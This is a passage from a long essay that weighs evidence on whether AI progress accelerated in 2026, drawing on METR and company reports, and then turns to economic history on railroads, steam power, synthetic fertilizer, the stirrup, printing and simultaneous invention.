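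*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reported no very large jumps as of August 2025, even though companies had trained several models on a much larger scale than GPT-4. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a better candidate for a jump. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the model made more than eight months' progress in two months on an index that combines many benchmarks. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with an unusual amount of computing power, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. It also considers whether Anthropic's choice of benchmarks exaggerated the gain.

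METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen people and saw internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's version of the index gave an estimate of 1.9, and other reasonable ways to analyze the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

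METR guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster.

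A single jump and a faster trend can look the same at first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could fit one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a step at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. The difference between a single jump and a faster trend grows with time. After two years, a single jump of six months leaves a company with two and a half years' progress at the old rate, while progress at 1.9 times that rate leaves it with nearly four.

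Google's evidence points to a smaller effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of it. But in an interview published by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have meant only that AI did much of the useful work, which could be true even if other stages of the work kept the overall pace the same. Google may also have sped up since the report. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, though Google was assessing its own models.

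Even a clear acceleration would not prove that progress feeds on itself. In a November essay, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into three links:

1. Better AI supplies more research labor.
2. More labor adds to the total research effort, unless researchers run short of computing power for experiments.
3. More effort produces better AI.

Davidson thinks the recent evidence makes the first link much stronger than he had believed. A doubling of speed without a matching increase in the growth of computing power is also evidence against the view of economists who expected a shortage of computing power to prevent any gain from extra labor. That shortage could still come later, and he has raised his estimate of the third link only slightly. He is unsure whether progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the research, but even if it did not, he expects complete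 automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### Trouble with the scale

All these comparisons assume that equal distances on a graph mean equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI works this way. One more degree on a thermometer always means the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on a benchmark might mean a trivial gain or an enormous one. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If Lewis is right, a finding that AI is improving "twice as fast" describes its scores better than its ability.

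METR's time horizon partly avoids this objection because it is measured in hours, which have a meaning outside the test. The growth rate also seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

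AI may still handle shorter tasks at work than it does on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's reported figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap at OpenAI was growing. Both measures could be accurate, because work at a company involves vague instructions and unwritten customs that a test leaves out. In that case, progress at work might be slower than progress on tests, or might come later.

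A jump can also appear on one measure but not on another. OpenAI's data on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, show a break from the earlier trend, but two indexes of AI capability do not. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) (roughly, "METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures").

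### Mathematics as a possible threshold

AI's success in mathematics in 2026 looked more like a jump than anything in METR's graphs. AI quickly went from solving exercises and competition problems to settling questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

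A threshold could explain much of this. An open problem stays open until somebody has a complete proof, so an AI that gets nine-tenths of the way scores the same as one that cannot begin. For a simplified example, suppose a proof has 200 steps, an AI has the same chance of an error at each step, and one error ruins the proof. Suppose also that the AI can make 1,000 independent attempts and a proof checker will identify a correct one.

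| Chance of an error at each step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004% | 3% |
| 4% | 0.03% | 25% |
| 3% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 2% | 2% | nearly 100% |

An improvement from 95% to 97% accuracy at each step is barely noticeable in ordinary use, but here it turns near-certain failure into probable success. Without the checker, somebody would have to find the two or three good proofs among a thousand plausible-looking ones. Real attempts are less independent than this example assumes, and if a proof needs an idea that the model never has, more attempts will not help.

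Some of the leap may also reflect a faster trend, since models were improving faster in 2026, at least by METR's measures. Another possible cause is that companies spent much more on famous problems because solving them brought publicity, much as the German army wanted a gun that could reach Paris. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how close earlier models had come to the same proofs with the same effort. Historians of flight have that kind of record because people measured the speed of airplanes long before any could cross an ocean.

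The threshold explanation fits the contrast between mathematics and work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. A count of useful tests would therefore show no progress. But METR also rated the quality of the work, and newer models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

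If that improvement continues, the number of useful designs could suddenly go from none to many. The same may be true of choosing research questions or running a whole project, where a small difference in quality could decide whether a company still needs people for that work. Lewis similarly argues that even a very low success rate at scientific breakthroughs would transform the world, and that further improvement would add less. Nobody yet knows where these thresholds are. A model also cannot make a thousand quick attempts at a research program that takes months to judge.

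### The gap between leaders and followers

A jump helps one developer dominate only if the others do not soon make the same jump. One of the largest measured jumps in 2026 came from Google, which was catching up. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's new model 53 on the firm's intelligence index, the same score as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model of comparable rank, released more than seven months earlier, scored 30.

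Other measures also show a close race. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put models from Anthropic and OpenAI level at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, with Google just behind. In cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leaders, a little more than their four-month lag in general ability this year and about the same as the average lag of Chinese models.

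These comparisons cover mostly released models, and the companies keep stronger ones for themselves. METR's estimate of acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models, so Anthropic might be moving ahead of the others. Bot Mutiny reports less dramatic explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic has moved ahead, the public rankings will show it only when the company releases the models.

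Now that progress is faster, the same delay also leaves a follower further behind. A follower six months behind trails by a factor of 1.8 if capability doubles every seven months, but by 3.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and would have to cut its delay to about three months to get back to 1.8. Competitors have so far stayed roughly the same time apart, so the gap in ability on METR's scale has grown even without a breakthrough that only one of them made.

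## Whether economies could have done without railroads, steam or synthetic fertilizer

The *Great Eastern* was centuries ahead of the trend in ship sizes, but hardly anyone would have missed it. To learn whether people could have managed without an invention, economists work out what they would have used instead and what it would have cost. The most detailed work of this kind is on the American railroads. The engineer Thomas Curtis Clarke wrote in 1889 that the world had changed more since Napoleon than between Julius Caesar and Napoleon, chiefly because of railways. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux* (2001) quotes him alongside the economist Robert Fogel, who in 1964 called the belief that the nineteenth century had no effective alternative to the railroad "without empirical foundation."

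### Fogel's social saving

When Fogel began his research, most historians agreed with Clarke. W. W. Rostow, known for the idea that economies "take off" into sustained growth, put the United States first among the countries where railroads had been decisive. Chicago had overtaken St. Louis as the commercial center of the West because it had better rail connections. In the early 1850s boats carried six times as much freight as railroads, but by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats.

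Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, answered that such facts showed only that the railroads and the economy had grown together. If a canal and a railroad can do the same job, a small discount is enough to move nearly all the freight to the railroad. The railroad then dominates the trade while saving the country very little. What matters is how much more the same shipments would have cost without it, which Fogel called the social saving:

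social saving = (*P*<sub>old</sub> − *P*<sub>new</sub>) × *Q*

Here *P*<sub>old</sub> is the price of the alternative, *P*<sub>new</sub> the price of the new technology and *Q* the quantity people actually shipped with it. Suppose railroads carry 10 million tons at $3 a ton, the same freight would cost $5 a ton by canal, and the country's output is worth $1 billion. The social saving is $20 million, or 2% of output.

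This overstates the true loss, because people would ship less at $5 a ton. If they shipped only 6 million tons, and demand fell in a straight line between the two prices, losing the railroads would cost them $16 million. Fogel knew this and wanted an upper limit, since even an exaggerated figure would support his case if it was small. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) shows that the exaggeration grows with the size of the improvement. If an invention cuts a price to a tenth and customers keep spending the same total amount, the true gain is only about a quarter of the social saving.

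Fogel started with the long-distance trade in wheat, corn, beef and pork from Midwestern cities to the East and South. Boats had low freight rates, but he added the costs those rates left out, such as lost cargoes, extra handling, slower delivery and canals that froze in winter. In his 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, he estimated that railroads saved the equivalent of 0.6% of national output on this trade in 1890. In an admiring review, the economic historian Lance Davis criticizes Fogel for proposing a mathematical method for finding the cheapest routes but assuming the answer instead of calculating it.

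Short trips between farms and nearby markets mattered more, because the alternative was often a wagon, which cost more than thirty times as much per mile as a train. If wagons had been the only alternative for all freight, Leunig reports, the social saving would have exceeded a third of national income. Fogel thought that comparison made no sense, because nobody would pay more to haul a crop than the crop was worth. Farmers would have abandoned some land, and investors would have dug more canals. He planned 37 canals totaling 5,000 miles, checking the gradients on detailed maps. He put the saving on short trips at 2.1% to 2.8% of output without these canals, depending on the method, and at about 1% if they were built and roads were improved.

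Fogel's upper limit for the saving from railroads was 4.7% of output for all freight, excluding passengers. Later economists usually quote 2.7%, which matches the sum of his lower estimate for short trips and his figure for the long-distance trade. According to Davis, Fogel's main conclusion was that without railroads, Americans would have reached the income of January 1, 1890, by March 31 of the same year. Three months seems too short. If income per person was growing at 2% a year, three months' growth was only 0.5%, roughly the saving on long-distance farm trade alone. A loss of 2.7% equals about 16 months' growth, and 4.7% almost two and a half years'. Even that is a modest delay for an invention many people thought essential to the country's growth.

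Fogel also doubted that the railroads created American industry by buying its products. They accounted for 17% of the growth in iron output in the decades before the Civil War, and for less than 3% of the change in manufacturing overall. Another economist, Douglass North, had noticed that in 1860 the makers of iron stoves added as much value as the makers of rails.

### What the freight bill leaves out

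In 1969 the economist Paul David objected that cheap transport also makes other industries more productive. A foundry might spend $100,000 a year on its buildings and machines, plus $5 on labor and materials for each stove. If it can sell only to nearby towns and makes 20,000 stoves a year, each costs $10 to make. If the railroad lets it sell 50,000 across several states, each costs $7. Fogel's formula includes the savings on freight but not the $3 saved on making each stove.

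David suggested that the full benefit of railroads might be ten times the social saving. Leunig accepts the principle but points out that David named no industry in which this had happened and estimated no effect. Leunig himself gives the example of Sears, a mail-order company whose 1897 catalog ran to 786 pages. Sears could keep its costs down only by selling on an enormous scale, which required faster and more reliable delivery than canals could provide. However, a study of Britain in 1911 found that cheap rail transport had brought firms little further gain from moving closer together, because canals had already allowed them to do so.

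If David was right, Fogel's figure was not an upper limit. Fogel had assumed that any fall in shipments would make the loss smaller, because people would give up only the shipments they valued least. But if the foundry shipped fewer stoves, each stove it still made would cost more to make.

### Measuring access to markets

In 2016 Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck tried a different approach. They worked out how easily each American county could trade with every other county, by rail, water or wagon, and combined the results into a measure called market access:

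*MA<sub>o</sub>* = Σ *τ<sub>od</sub>*<sup>−θ</sup> × *L<sub>d</sub>*

The formula adds up the population *L* of every other county *d*, but gives less weight to counties that are expensive to reach from county *o*. Here *τ* is the cost of delivered goods relative to their price at the factory gate, and *θ* determines how quickly trade falls as delivery costs rise.

In later work, Hornbeck used an average value of about $39 a ton for goods and a *θ* of about 3. Moving a ton 100 miles cost $23 by wagon and $1.63 by rail, including loading and unloading. A city of 100,000 people at that distance therefore counts as about 24,000 people if it can be reached only by wagon, and as about 88,000 if there is a railroad.

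Donaldson and Hornbeck assumed that the benefits of market access ended up in the price of farmland, since land cannot move to a better location. They estimated that without railroads, farmland in 1890 would have lost 60% of its value, a loss worth 3.2% of national output a year. This was almost the same as Fogel's result, though they used a quite different method. But they also shared his assumption that the rest of the economy already worked efficiently.

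*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) dropped that assumption and got a much larger figure. It used census data on factories in 1,802 counties, where manufacturers typically spent only about 80 cents on labor, materials and capital for each dollar of sales. In an efficient market, a factory expands until another $100 of spending brings in only $100, so making slightly more or less has almost no effect on the country's wealth. But many American factories stopped well short of that point, perhaps because little competition let them keep prices high, or because they could not borrow enough to grow. If such a factory could turn another $100 of leather and labor into boots worth $120, then cheap transport that led it to make those boots created $20 of value that does not appear in freight bills. Chicago Booth Review's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* (2023)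 gives the example of a county where one dominant textile company makes too little cloth, so any increase in output is unusually valuable.

To test whether better access led to growth, Hornbeck and Rotemberg compared counties within the same state between 1860 and 1880. When a county's market access rose by one standard deviation more than its neighbors', its productivity rose by about 20% more. (By productivity they mean the value of a county's output minus the cost of everything used to make it.) Railroad companies may have built lines to places that were about to prosper anyway, but the result held when the researchers allowed for local construction and relied on changes in access from lines built hundreds of miles away. The gains came from an increase in the number of factories. Factories did not become more efficient, and the gap between their costs and sales did not narrow.

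They then used a model of the whole economy to remove the railroads of 1890.

| Change to the transport network | What happens to the population | Loss of national productivity |
|---|---|---|
| No railroads | Falls by 66% | 26.7% |
| No railroads | Falls by 33% | 14% |
| No railroads | Stays the same | 5.5% |
| No railroads, but Fogel's extra canals | Free to fall | 23.5% |
| Only the railroads of 1860 | Free to fall | 15.6% |
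| All railroads, at twice the price | Free to fall | 8.7% |

The main estimate was 25% in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2019), 28% in a later draft that Chicago Booth Review reported, and 26.7% in the published version. The losses come on top of the direct cost of more expensive transport, which Fogel put at 2.7% of output. Even with the population unchanged, the two together come to about 8% of output, three times Fogel's figure.

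### Whether a quarter is enough

The finding on canals weakens Fogel's argument most. In his calculation, canals more than halved the higher estimate of the loss on short trips, but in the new model they make up for only 12% of the loss. Canals need water and fairly level ground, so many counties would still have depended on wagons. By contrast, if rail freight had cost twice as much, Americans would still have kept two-thirds of the benefit of the railroads. Hornbeck and Rotemberg conclude that the railroads "would not have been easily replaced."

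But most of the 26.7% loss comes from a smaller population. The model lets the population shrink until the remaining workers are as well off as workers actually were in 1890, which leaves the United States with a third as many people. Many of the missing people would have stayed in Europe and produced something there, so the world would have lost less than the country did. If the population had been as large as it actually was, productivity would have fallen by only 5.5%, but crowding and higher prices would have cut workers' real wages by about a third. Both scenarios differ greatly from the actual United States of 1890, so the 5.5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the country could have done without railroads.

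The census lacked detailed costs for farms and other businesses, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg also assume that these fell as far short of efficient production as factories in the same county did. If only factories fell short, the estimated loss drops to 16.5%. The published margin of error, from about 25% to 27%, covers uncertainty in measuring the factories' costs but not in assumptions like this one.

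The model also leaves out anything people would have invented in response. Without railroads, they would have had a stronger reason to improve roads and develop motor trucks. On the other hand, the model assumes that factories would have been just as good at turning materials into products, though railroads may have helped new methods spread. Hornbeck and Rotemberg put the loss at about 12 years of productivity growth in manufacturing. By that measure, Americans needed railroads to settle the continent as quickly as they did, but they could probably have built an industrial economy later, and closer to the water, without them.

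A counterfactual without railroads also removes much more than one invention. The technology was already well established by 1850, but if construction had stopped then, the loss in 1890 would still have been 22.3%. Most of the benefit came from four decades of further building by many companies. No single route was decisive either. Leunig cites the economist Albert Fishlow's calculation that the main lines produced only 8% of the total social saving, because they tended to follow routes that already had good waterways.

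### The slow arrival of steam

Steam power has an even bigger reputation than the railroad, as the general-purpose technology behind the Industrial Revolution. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) estimated how much steam added to British output per worker each year. Its method, growth accounting, adds two effects. The first comes from giving each worker more steam power, and equals the growth in horsepower per worker multiplied by the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines. The second comes from producing each unit of power more cheaply.

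Between 1870 and 1910, for example, horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and income from steam engines made up 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of 0.09 percentage points a year. The annual cost of one horsepower also roughly halved over those forty years, which by 1910 was saving the country 1.8% of its output, or 0.05 percentage points for each year. Crafts made similar estimates for the railways.

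| Period | Steam engines in industry | Railways | Total added to growth in output per worker (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam therefore added almost nothing to growth during the period usually called the Industrial Revolution. Watt patented his engine in 1769, and the published version of the study, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts steam's greatest effect on growth about a hundred years later. Even at its peak, steam added less each year than computers and telecommunications added in the United States between 1974 and 1990, when economists complained that they could not find the benefits of computers in the statistics. The contributions in the table add up to an increase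 of about 23% in output per worker over the whole century and a half.

The delay came mainly from the engines. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that took the earlier type 30. High-pressure engines needed 5 pounds for the same work in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. High pressure required stronger boilers, which became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s. Until then a waterwheel was often just as good. In 1830 Britain got 160,000 horsepower from steam and the same from water. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and most farms and offices used none. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) finds that British output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, which makes it hard to credit any invention of the time with a sudden transformation.

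Growth accounting does not measure what Britain would have lost without steam. The money that went into engines would have paid for something else, perhaps more waterwheels, so the table may overstate the loss. The table also leaves out improvements that steam made possible in other industries. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, because inventors first developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. He thinks they may have mattered more later, when better engines encouraged larger factories and steamships cut the cost of foreign trade. If British manufacturers also produced too little, as the American ones apparently did, cheap power would have brought further gains that his method leaves out.

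The waterwheel was also a better substitute for steam in 1800 than a century later. By 1907 Britain was using 9.7 million horsepower of steam, 54 times what it got from water, and its rivers almost certainly could not have supplied that much power. An invention that was easy to do without at first may become very hard to replace after the economy has grown around it. The same thing happened on a much larger scale with nitrogen fertilizer.

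### Ammonia and the food supply

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78% nitrogen, but the nitrogen atoms come in tightly bound pairs that plants cannot use. Before the twentieth century, farmers relied mostly on manure, crop waste and plants such as beans and clover, whose roots house bacteria that split the pairs. They also bought guano (seabird droppings) and sodium nitrate from the deserts of Chile. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that wheat-eating nations would run short of food unless chemists found a way to get nitrogen from the air.

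The German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated one in 1909. The reaction combines nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N<sub>2</sub> + 3H<sub>2</sub> ⇌ 2NH<sub>3</sub>

Making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen is difficult because the reaction can also run in reverse. Heat speeds it up but also breaks up more of the ammonia. High pressure favors ammonia, because four molecules of gas turn into two, which take up less room. Haber used high pressure, enough heat to keep the reaction going and a catalyst to speed it up. Only a small part of the gas turned into ammonia on each pass, so he removed the ammonia and sent the remaining gas through again.

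Haber's catalyst, osmium, was far too rare for industrial use. At the chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch's team tested thousands of alternatives and settled on iron with small amounts of other substances. Carl Bosch had to build the reactors. Early ones burst because hot hydrogen seeped into their steel walls and reacted with the carbon that made the steel strong. Bosch lined the reactors with soft iron, which contains little carbon, and drilled small holes in the outer steel shell to release the hydrogen that leaked through the lining. The first full-scale plant opened in 1913 at Oppau in Germany. Modern plants still use the Haber-Bosch process, typically at 400 to 500 degrees Celsius and 100 to 250 times normal air pressure, and get most of their hydrogen from natural gas or coal.

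In *Enriching the Earth* (2001), Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and food, estimated that about 40% of the world's people depended on this process for their food. He later wrote that nearly four billion people alive in 2020 would not have been alive without it. The reasoning, in round numbers, is that if synthetic fertilizer supplies half of the nitrogen in the world's crops, and those crops provide four-fifths of the protein people eat, directly or as animal feed, then the fertilizer accounts for 40% of their protein. Grazing land and fish provide most of the remaining fifth.

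No estimate for steam or the railroads comes close to Smil's for fertilizer. But his estimate holds everything else constant, which is the weakness Fogel's critics found in the social saving. Crops take up only about half of the nitrogen that farmers apply, and farmers feed a large part of the harvest to animals. With less fertilizer, people could have wasted less of it, eaten less meat, planted more beans and plowed more land. Population would also have grown more slowly as food became expensive, so many of the four billion people in Smil's figure would never have been born, rather than starved.

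Haber's process also had competitors. A factory in Norway was already making nitrogen fertilizer by passing air through an electric arc, and others made a compound called cyanamide from lime, coke and nitrogen. Haber's process displaced both methods because it was cheaper. The arc process needed roughly 67 megawatt-hours of electricity per ton of nitrogen. Using it to make the roughly 110 million tons that farmers now use each year would take nearly a quarter of the world's electricity. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the nitrogen would cost about $3,350 a ton, compared with perhaps $600 for nitrogen from ammonia. Fogel's formula then gives a social saving of about $300 billion, or 0.3% of world output, a smaller share than he found for the railroads.

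That figure is much too reassuring, because it is calculated as if farmers would have bought the same amount at more than five times the price. They would have bought less and grown less food, and people can't cut back on food as they can on freight. Cheap electricity is also recent. In 1970 the arc process would have needed around two-fifths of the world's electricity to make as much fertilizer as farmers were using. Cyanamide took much less electricity, so the penalty would probably have been smaller, and chemists would have kept improving both methods. Rich countries could probably have managed, but farmers in India and Pakistan, who were just adopting new varieties of wheat that needed a lot of fertilizer, would have had a much harder time paying for it.

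## Whether an invention, or being first to own it, fixed what followed

By 1915 BASF was supplying Germany's explosives factories using the ammonia process it had developed for fertilizer. Even an invention that is very hard to replace can leave people free to decide how to use it. Some historians have argued that certain inventions left much less choice, and that any society adopting them would change in a particular way. Popular history often treats the inventor, or whoever owned the invention first, as decisive instead. Historians can test the claim about societies by comparing places that had the same invention, and the claim about inventors by looking for rivals who were close to the same result.

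### The stirrup and feudalism

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup brought about feudalism. Hemming explains in *The Great Stirrup Controversy* that historians of the time used "feudalism" to mean a system in which a lord gave land to a lesser nobleman, who in return swore loyalty and usually fought for him on horseback.

White thought that a rider without stirrups had to strike with the strength of his arm. Once he could brace his feet, he only had to guide the lance while the horse supplied the force. White wrote that the stirrup "replaced human energy with animal power" (quoted in Tedium, 2022). According to White, Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks in what are now France and Germany, saw the stirrup's potential in the 730s and began to rely on cavalry instead of foot soldiers. Warhorses were expensive to keep,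 so Martel gave his warriors land to support them, and his successors spread the system across much of Europe. The German historian Heinrich Brunner had already traced feudalism to Frankish cavalry in 1887, as Gans (2002) notes in *The great stirrup controversy*, and White added the stirrup as the reason for the shift to cavalry.

In a 1963 review, Peter Sawyer accused White of "technical determinism", and Rodney Hilton made a similar attack on White's chapter about the plow. The main difficulty was that many other peoples had stirrups. Chinese riders used them by the fourth century. The Avars, who came from the steppe, brought them to central Europe in the sixth, and the Byzantine cavalry had them soon afterward. None of these peoples developed the Frankish system as a result. As the historian John Sloan points out, White therefore had to show why the stirrup should be tied so uniquely to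 Martel's dynasty. The Anglo-Saxons also knew about stirrups, but they fought the Normans on foot at Hastings in 1066.

White anticipated this objection. He wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter", and credited Martel with seeing and using what the stirrup made possible. This claim is much weaker than the one people remember, and the examples of the Avars and the Chinese do not refute it, because a society could have had the stirrup and ignored its possibilities.

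Later evidence weakened even the weaker claim. According to a summary by MIT OpenCourseWare (2016), Bernard Bachrach went through White's sources point by point in 1970 and argued that Martel's armies made little use of stirrups. Pictures from the period suggest that western riders did not adopt stirrups until at least a century after the cavalry White described was supposed to have transformed Europe. In the 1980s Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, reconstructed a Roman cavalry saddle, which had four tall horns to hold the rider in place. Ann Hyland, a historian and experienced rider, tried one on her own horse. Hemming considers their tests conclusive evidence that a rider can use a heavy lance at speed without stirrups.

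Some societies had stirrups but no feudalism, so the stirrup was not enough to produce it. The Roman saddle shows that Martel would not have needed stirrups for this kind of cavalry. Stirrups may still have made riders somewhat better or easier to train, and historians have not settled how feudal arrangements began. White's version has lasted anyway, and Hemming found something very close to it in the 2021 edition of a respected textbook.

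### What printing changed

Printing is a harder case because few historians doubt that it mattered. Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known argument for its importance in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Each copy a scribe made could add errors, and a rarely copied text might disappear. Printers could supply hundreds of readers in different cities with nearly the same text. Those readers could compare it with other books, report mistakes and expect a corrected edition. Eisenstein thought this helped scholars preserve the learning of the Renaissance, made Luther's protest too widespread to suppress, and let astronomers in different countries work from the same tables.

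Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that a press does not make books reliable. Printers corrected pages while the press was running and bound the old sheets with the new ones, so copies of Shakespeare's First Folio differ from one another. Other printers pirated popular books and introduced errors. Johns argued that readers came to trust print because people worked for generations to make it trustworthy, through guild rules, licensing and individual printers' reputations, so much of the credit belongs to these institutions rather than to the press. But he wrote mostly about seventeenth-century England, long after printing had replaced copying by hand, and bad printed books do not mean that scribes could have done as well.

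Economists had found almost no effect of printing on national income. One called it "unmeasurably small", since books were a tiny part of the economy. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared cities instead. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 European cities, about one in nine of those in the data. Few wage records survive, so Dittmar used population to measure prosperity, reasoning that people moved to cities where they could earn more. The comparison allows for a city's size, its access to the sea or a river, whether it had a university or was a capital, and how secure property was in its region.

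| Period | Extra growth of cities with early presses |
|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 7% (too uncertain to tell from zero) |
| 1500–1600 | 21% |
| 1500–1700 | 30% |
| 1500–1800 | 35% |

Only about a quarter of the cities compared for 1500 to 1600 had early presses, so Dittmar credits printing with 18% of all city growth in that century.

Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper for other reasons. To check, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg developed the craft and from which it spread. Good type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and for decades most of the people who knew how to make it had learned from Gutenberg's circle. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, though they had not been growing faster beforehand. Using only the differences in adoption that came from distance, Dittmar estimated that an early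 press made a city nearly 80% larger by 1600. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg gave no comparable result. But the margin of error around the 80% ranges from almost no effect to a tripling in size, so the lower figure in the table is a safer guide.

Most of the benefit went to ports. In cities without a port, the advantage of an early press was too small to distinguish from zero. Dittmar attributes the difference to the hundreds of handbooks that printers sold on arithmetic, bookkeeping and currency exchange, which were most useful to merchants in long-distance trade. Books were also heavy and easily damaged, and carrying them 360 kilometers by land could add 20% to the price, so it helped to live where they were printed. The result for ports rests on only 16 cities with early presses.

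Early presses did not bring faster growth everywhere. Between 1500 and 1600, cities with early presses grew more slowly than other cities in the Netherlands, and only slightly faster in Germany. Both regions suffered long religious wars, which the Reformation's printed pamphlets had helped to bring about, so printing may have made some cities richer and also helped to depopulate them. What people printed also mattered. In later work, Dittmar and Seabold connect business textbooks to city growth and Protestant writings to changes in how cities governed themselves, and find that competition among printers helped determine which books appeared.

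Comparing cities cannot measure everything printing did, because people in towns without a press also read books and felt the effects of the Reformation. Comparing Europe with East Asia, which had printing much earlier, is a better way to study these wider effects. The oldest surviving printed book with a date is a Buddhist text made in China in 868. A Chinese craftsman, Bi Sheng, made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s, and Koreans were printing with metal type decades before Gutenberg.

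Movable type led to nothing like the Reformation in China or Korea. Chinese printers mostly kept carving each page into a block of wood. They needed thousands of characters, so a set of type was a huge investment, while they could store a carved block until someone wanted more copies. Much of what they printed helped candidates study the official classics for the civil service examinations, which probably strengthened the existing order. In Korea the royal court controlled most of the metal type and used it for small editions. Japanese printers took up movable type around 1600, but went back to woodblocks within a few decades and built a large commercial book trade with them.

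A defender of Eisenstein could answer that woodblock printing is a different invention, and that East Asia never had cheap metal type in private hands. That may be right, but then the invention's effects depended on an alphabet with few letters, buyers with money, and rulers too divided to stop a printer from moving to the next town. Europe's output of books grew more than twice as fast after Gutenberg as before, and the Reformation probably wouldn't have spread so quickly without the press. Printing made some outcomes much easier to reach, but a Chinese official and a German preacher could use it for nearly opposite purposes.

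### Whether somebody else would have invented it

Gutenberg gained little from being first. He tried to keep the method secret. When an early partner died, Gutenberg sent a servant to take a press apart so the heirs would not learn how it worked. In 1455 his financier, Johann Fust, won a lawsuit against him and took over much of the equipment. Nobody published instructions for casting type until 1540, but by then workers had carried the craft all over Europe. Even Gutenberg's part in the invention is uncertain. Dittmar cites an analysis of a document Gutenberg printed in 1456, which found hundreds of different versions of each letter. Gutenberg may have cast only a few letters at a time, in which case other printers may have helped work out mass production.

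Many inventions have several plausible inventors. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, sunspots, oxygen and the telephone. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, found 261 cases in 1961 and remarked that scholars had independently noticed this pattern many times.

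*The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) extended the argument to the most famous inventions of the past two centuries. At least eight people have a claim to the steamboat. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office with plans for a telephone on the same day. Lemley explains such coincidences by shared knowledge and demand. When batteries suddenly become cheaper, for example, many people think of the same portable devices. He found few exceptions, and most were accidents, such as the mold that led Alexander Fleming to penicillin. Chester Carlson's photocopier was almost the only planned invention for which he could find no close rival.

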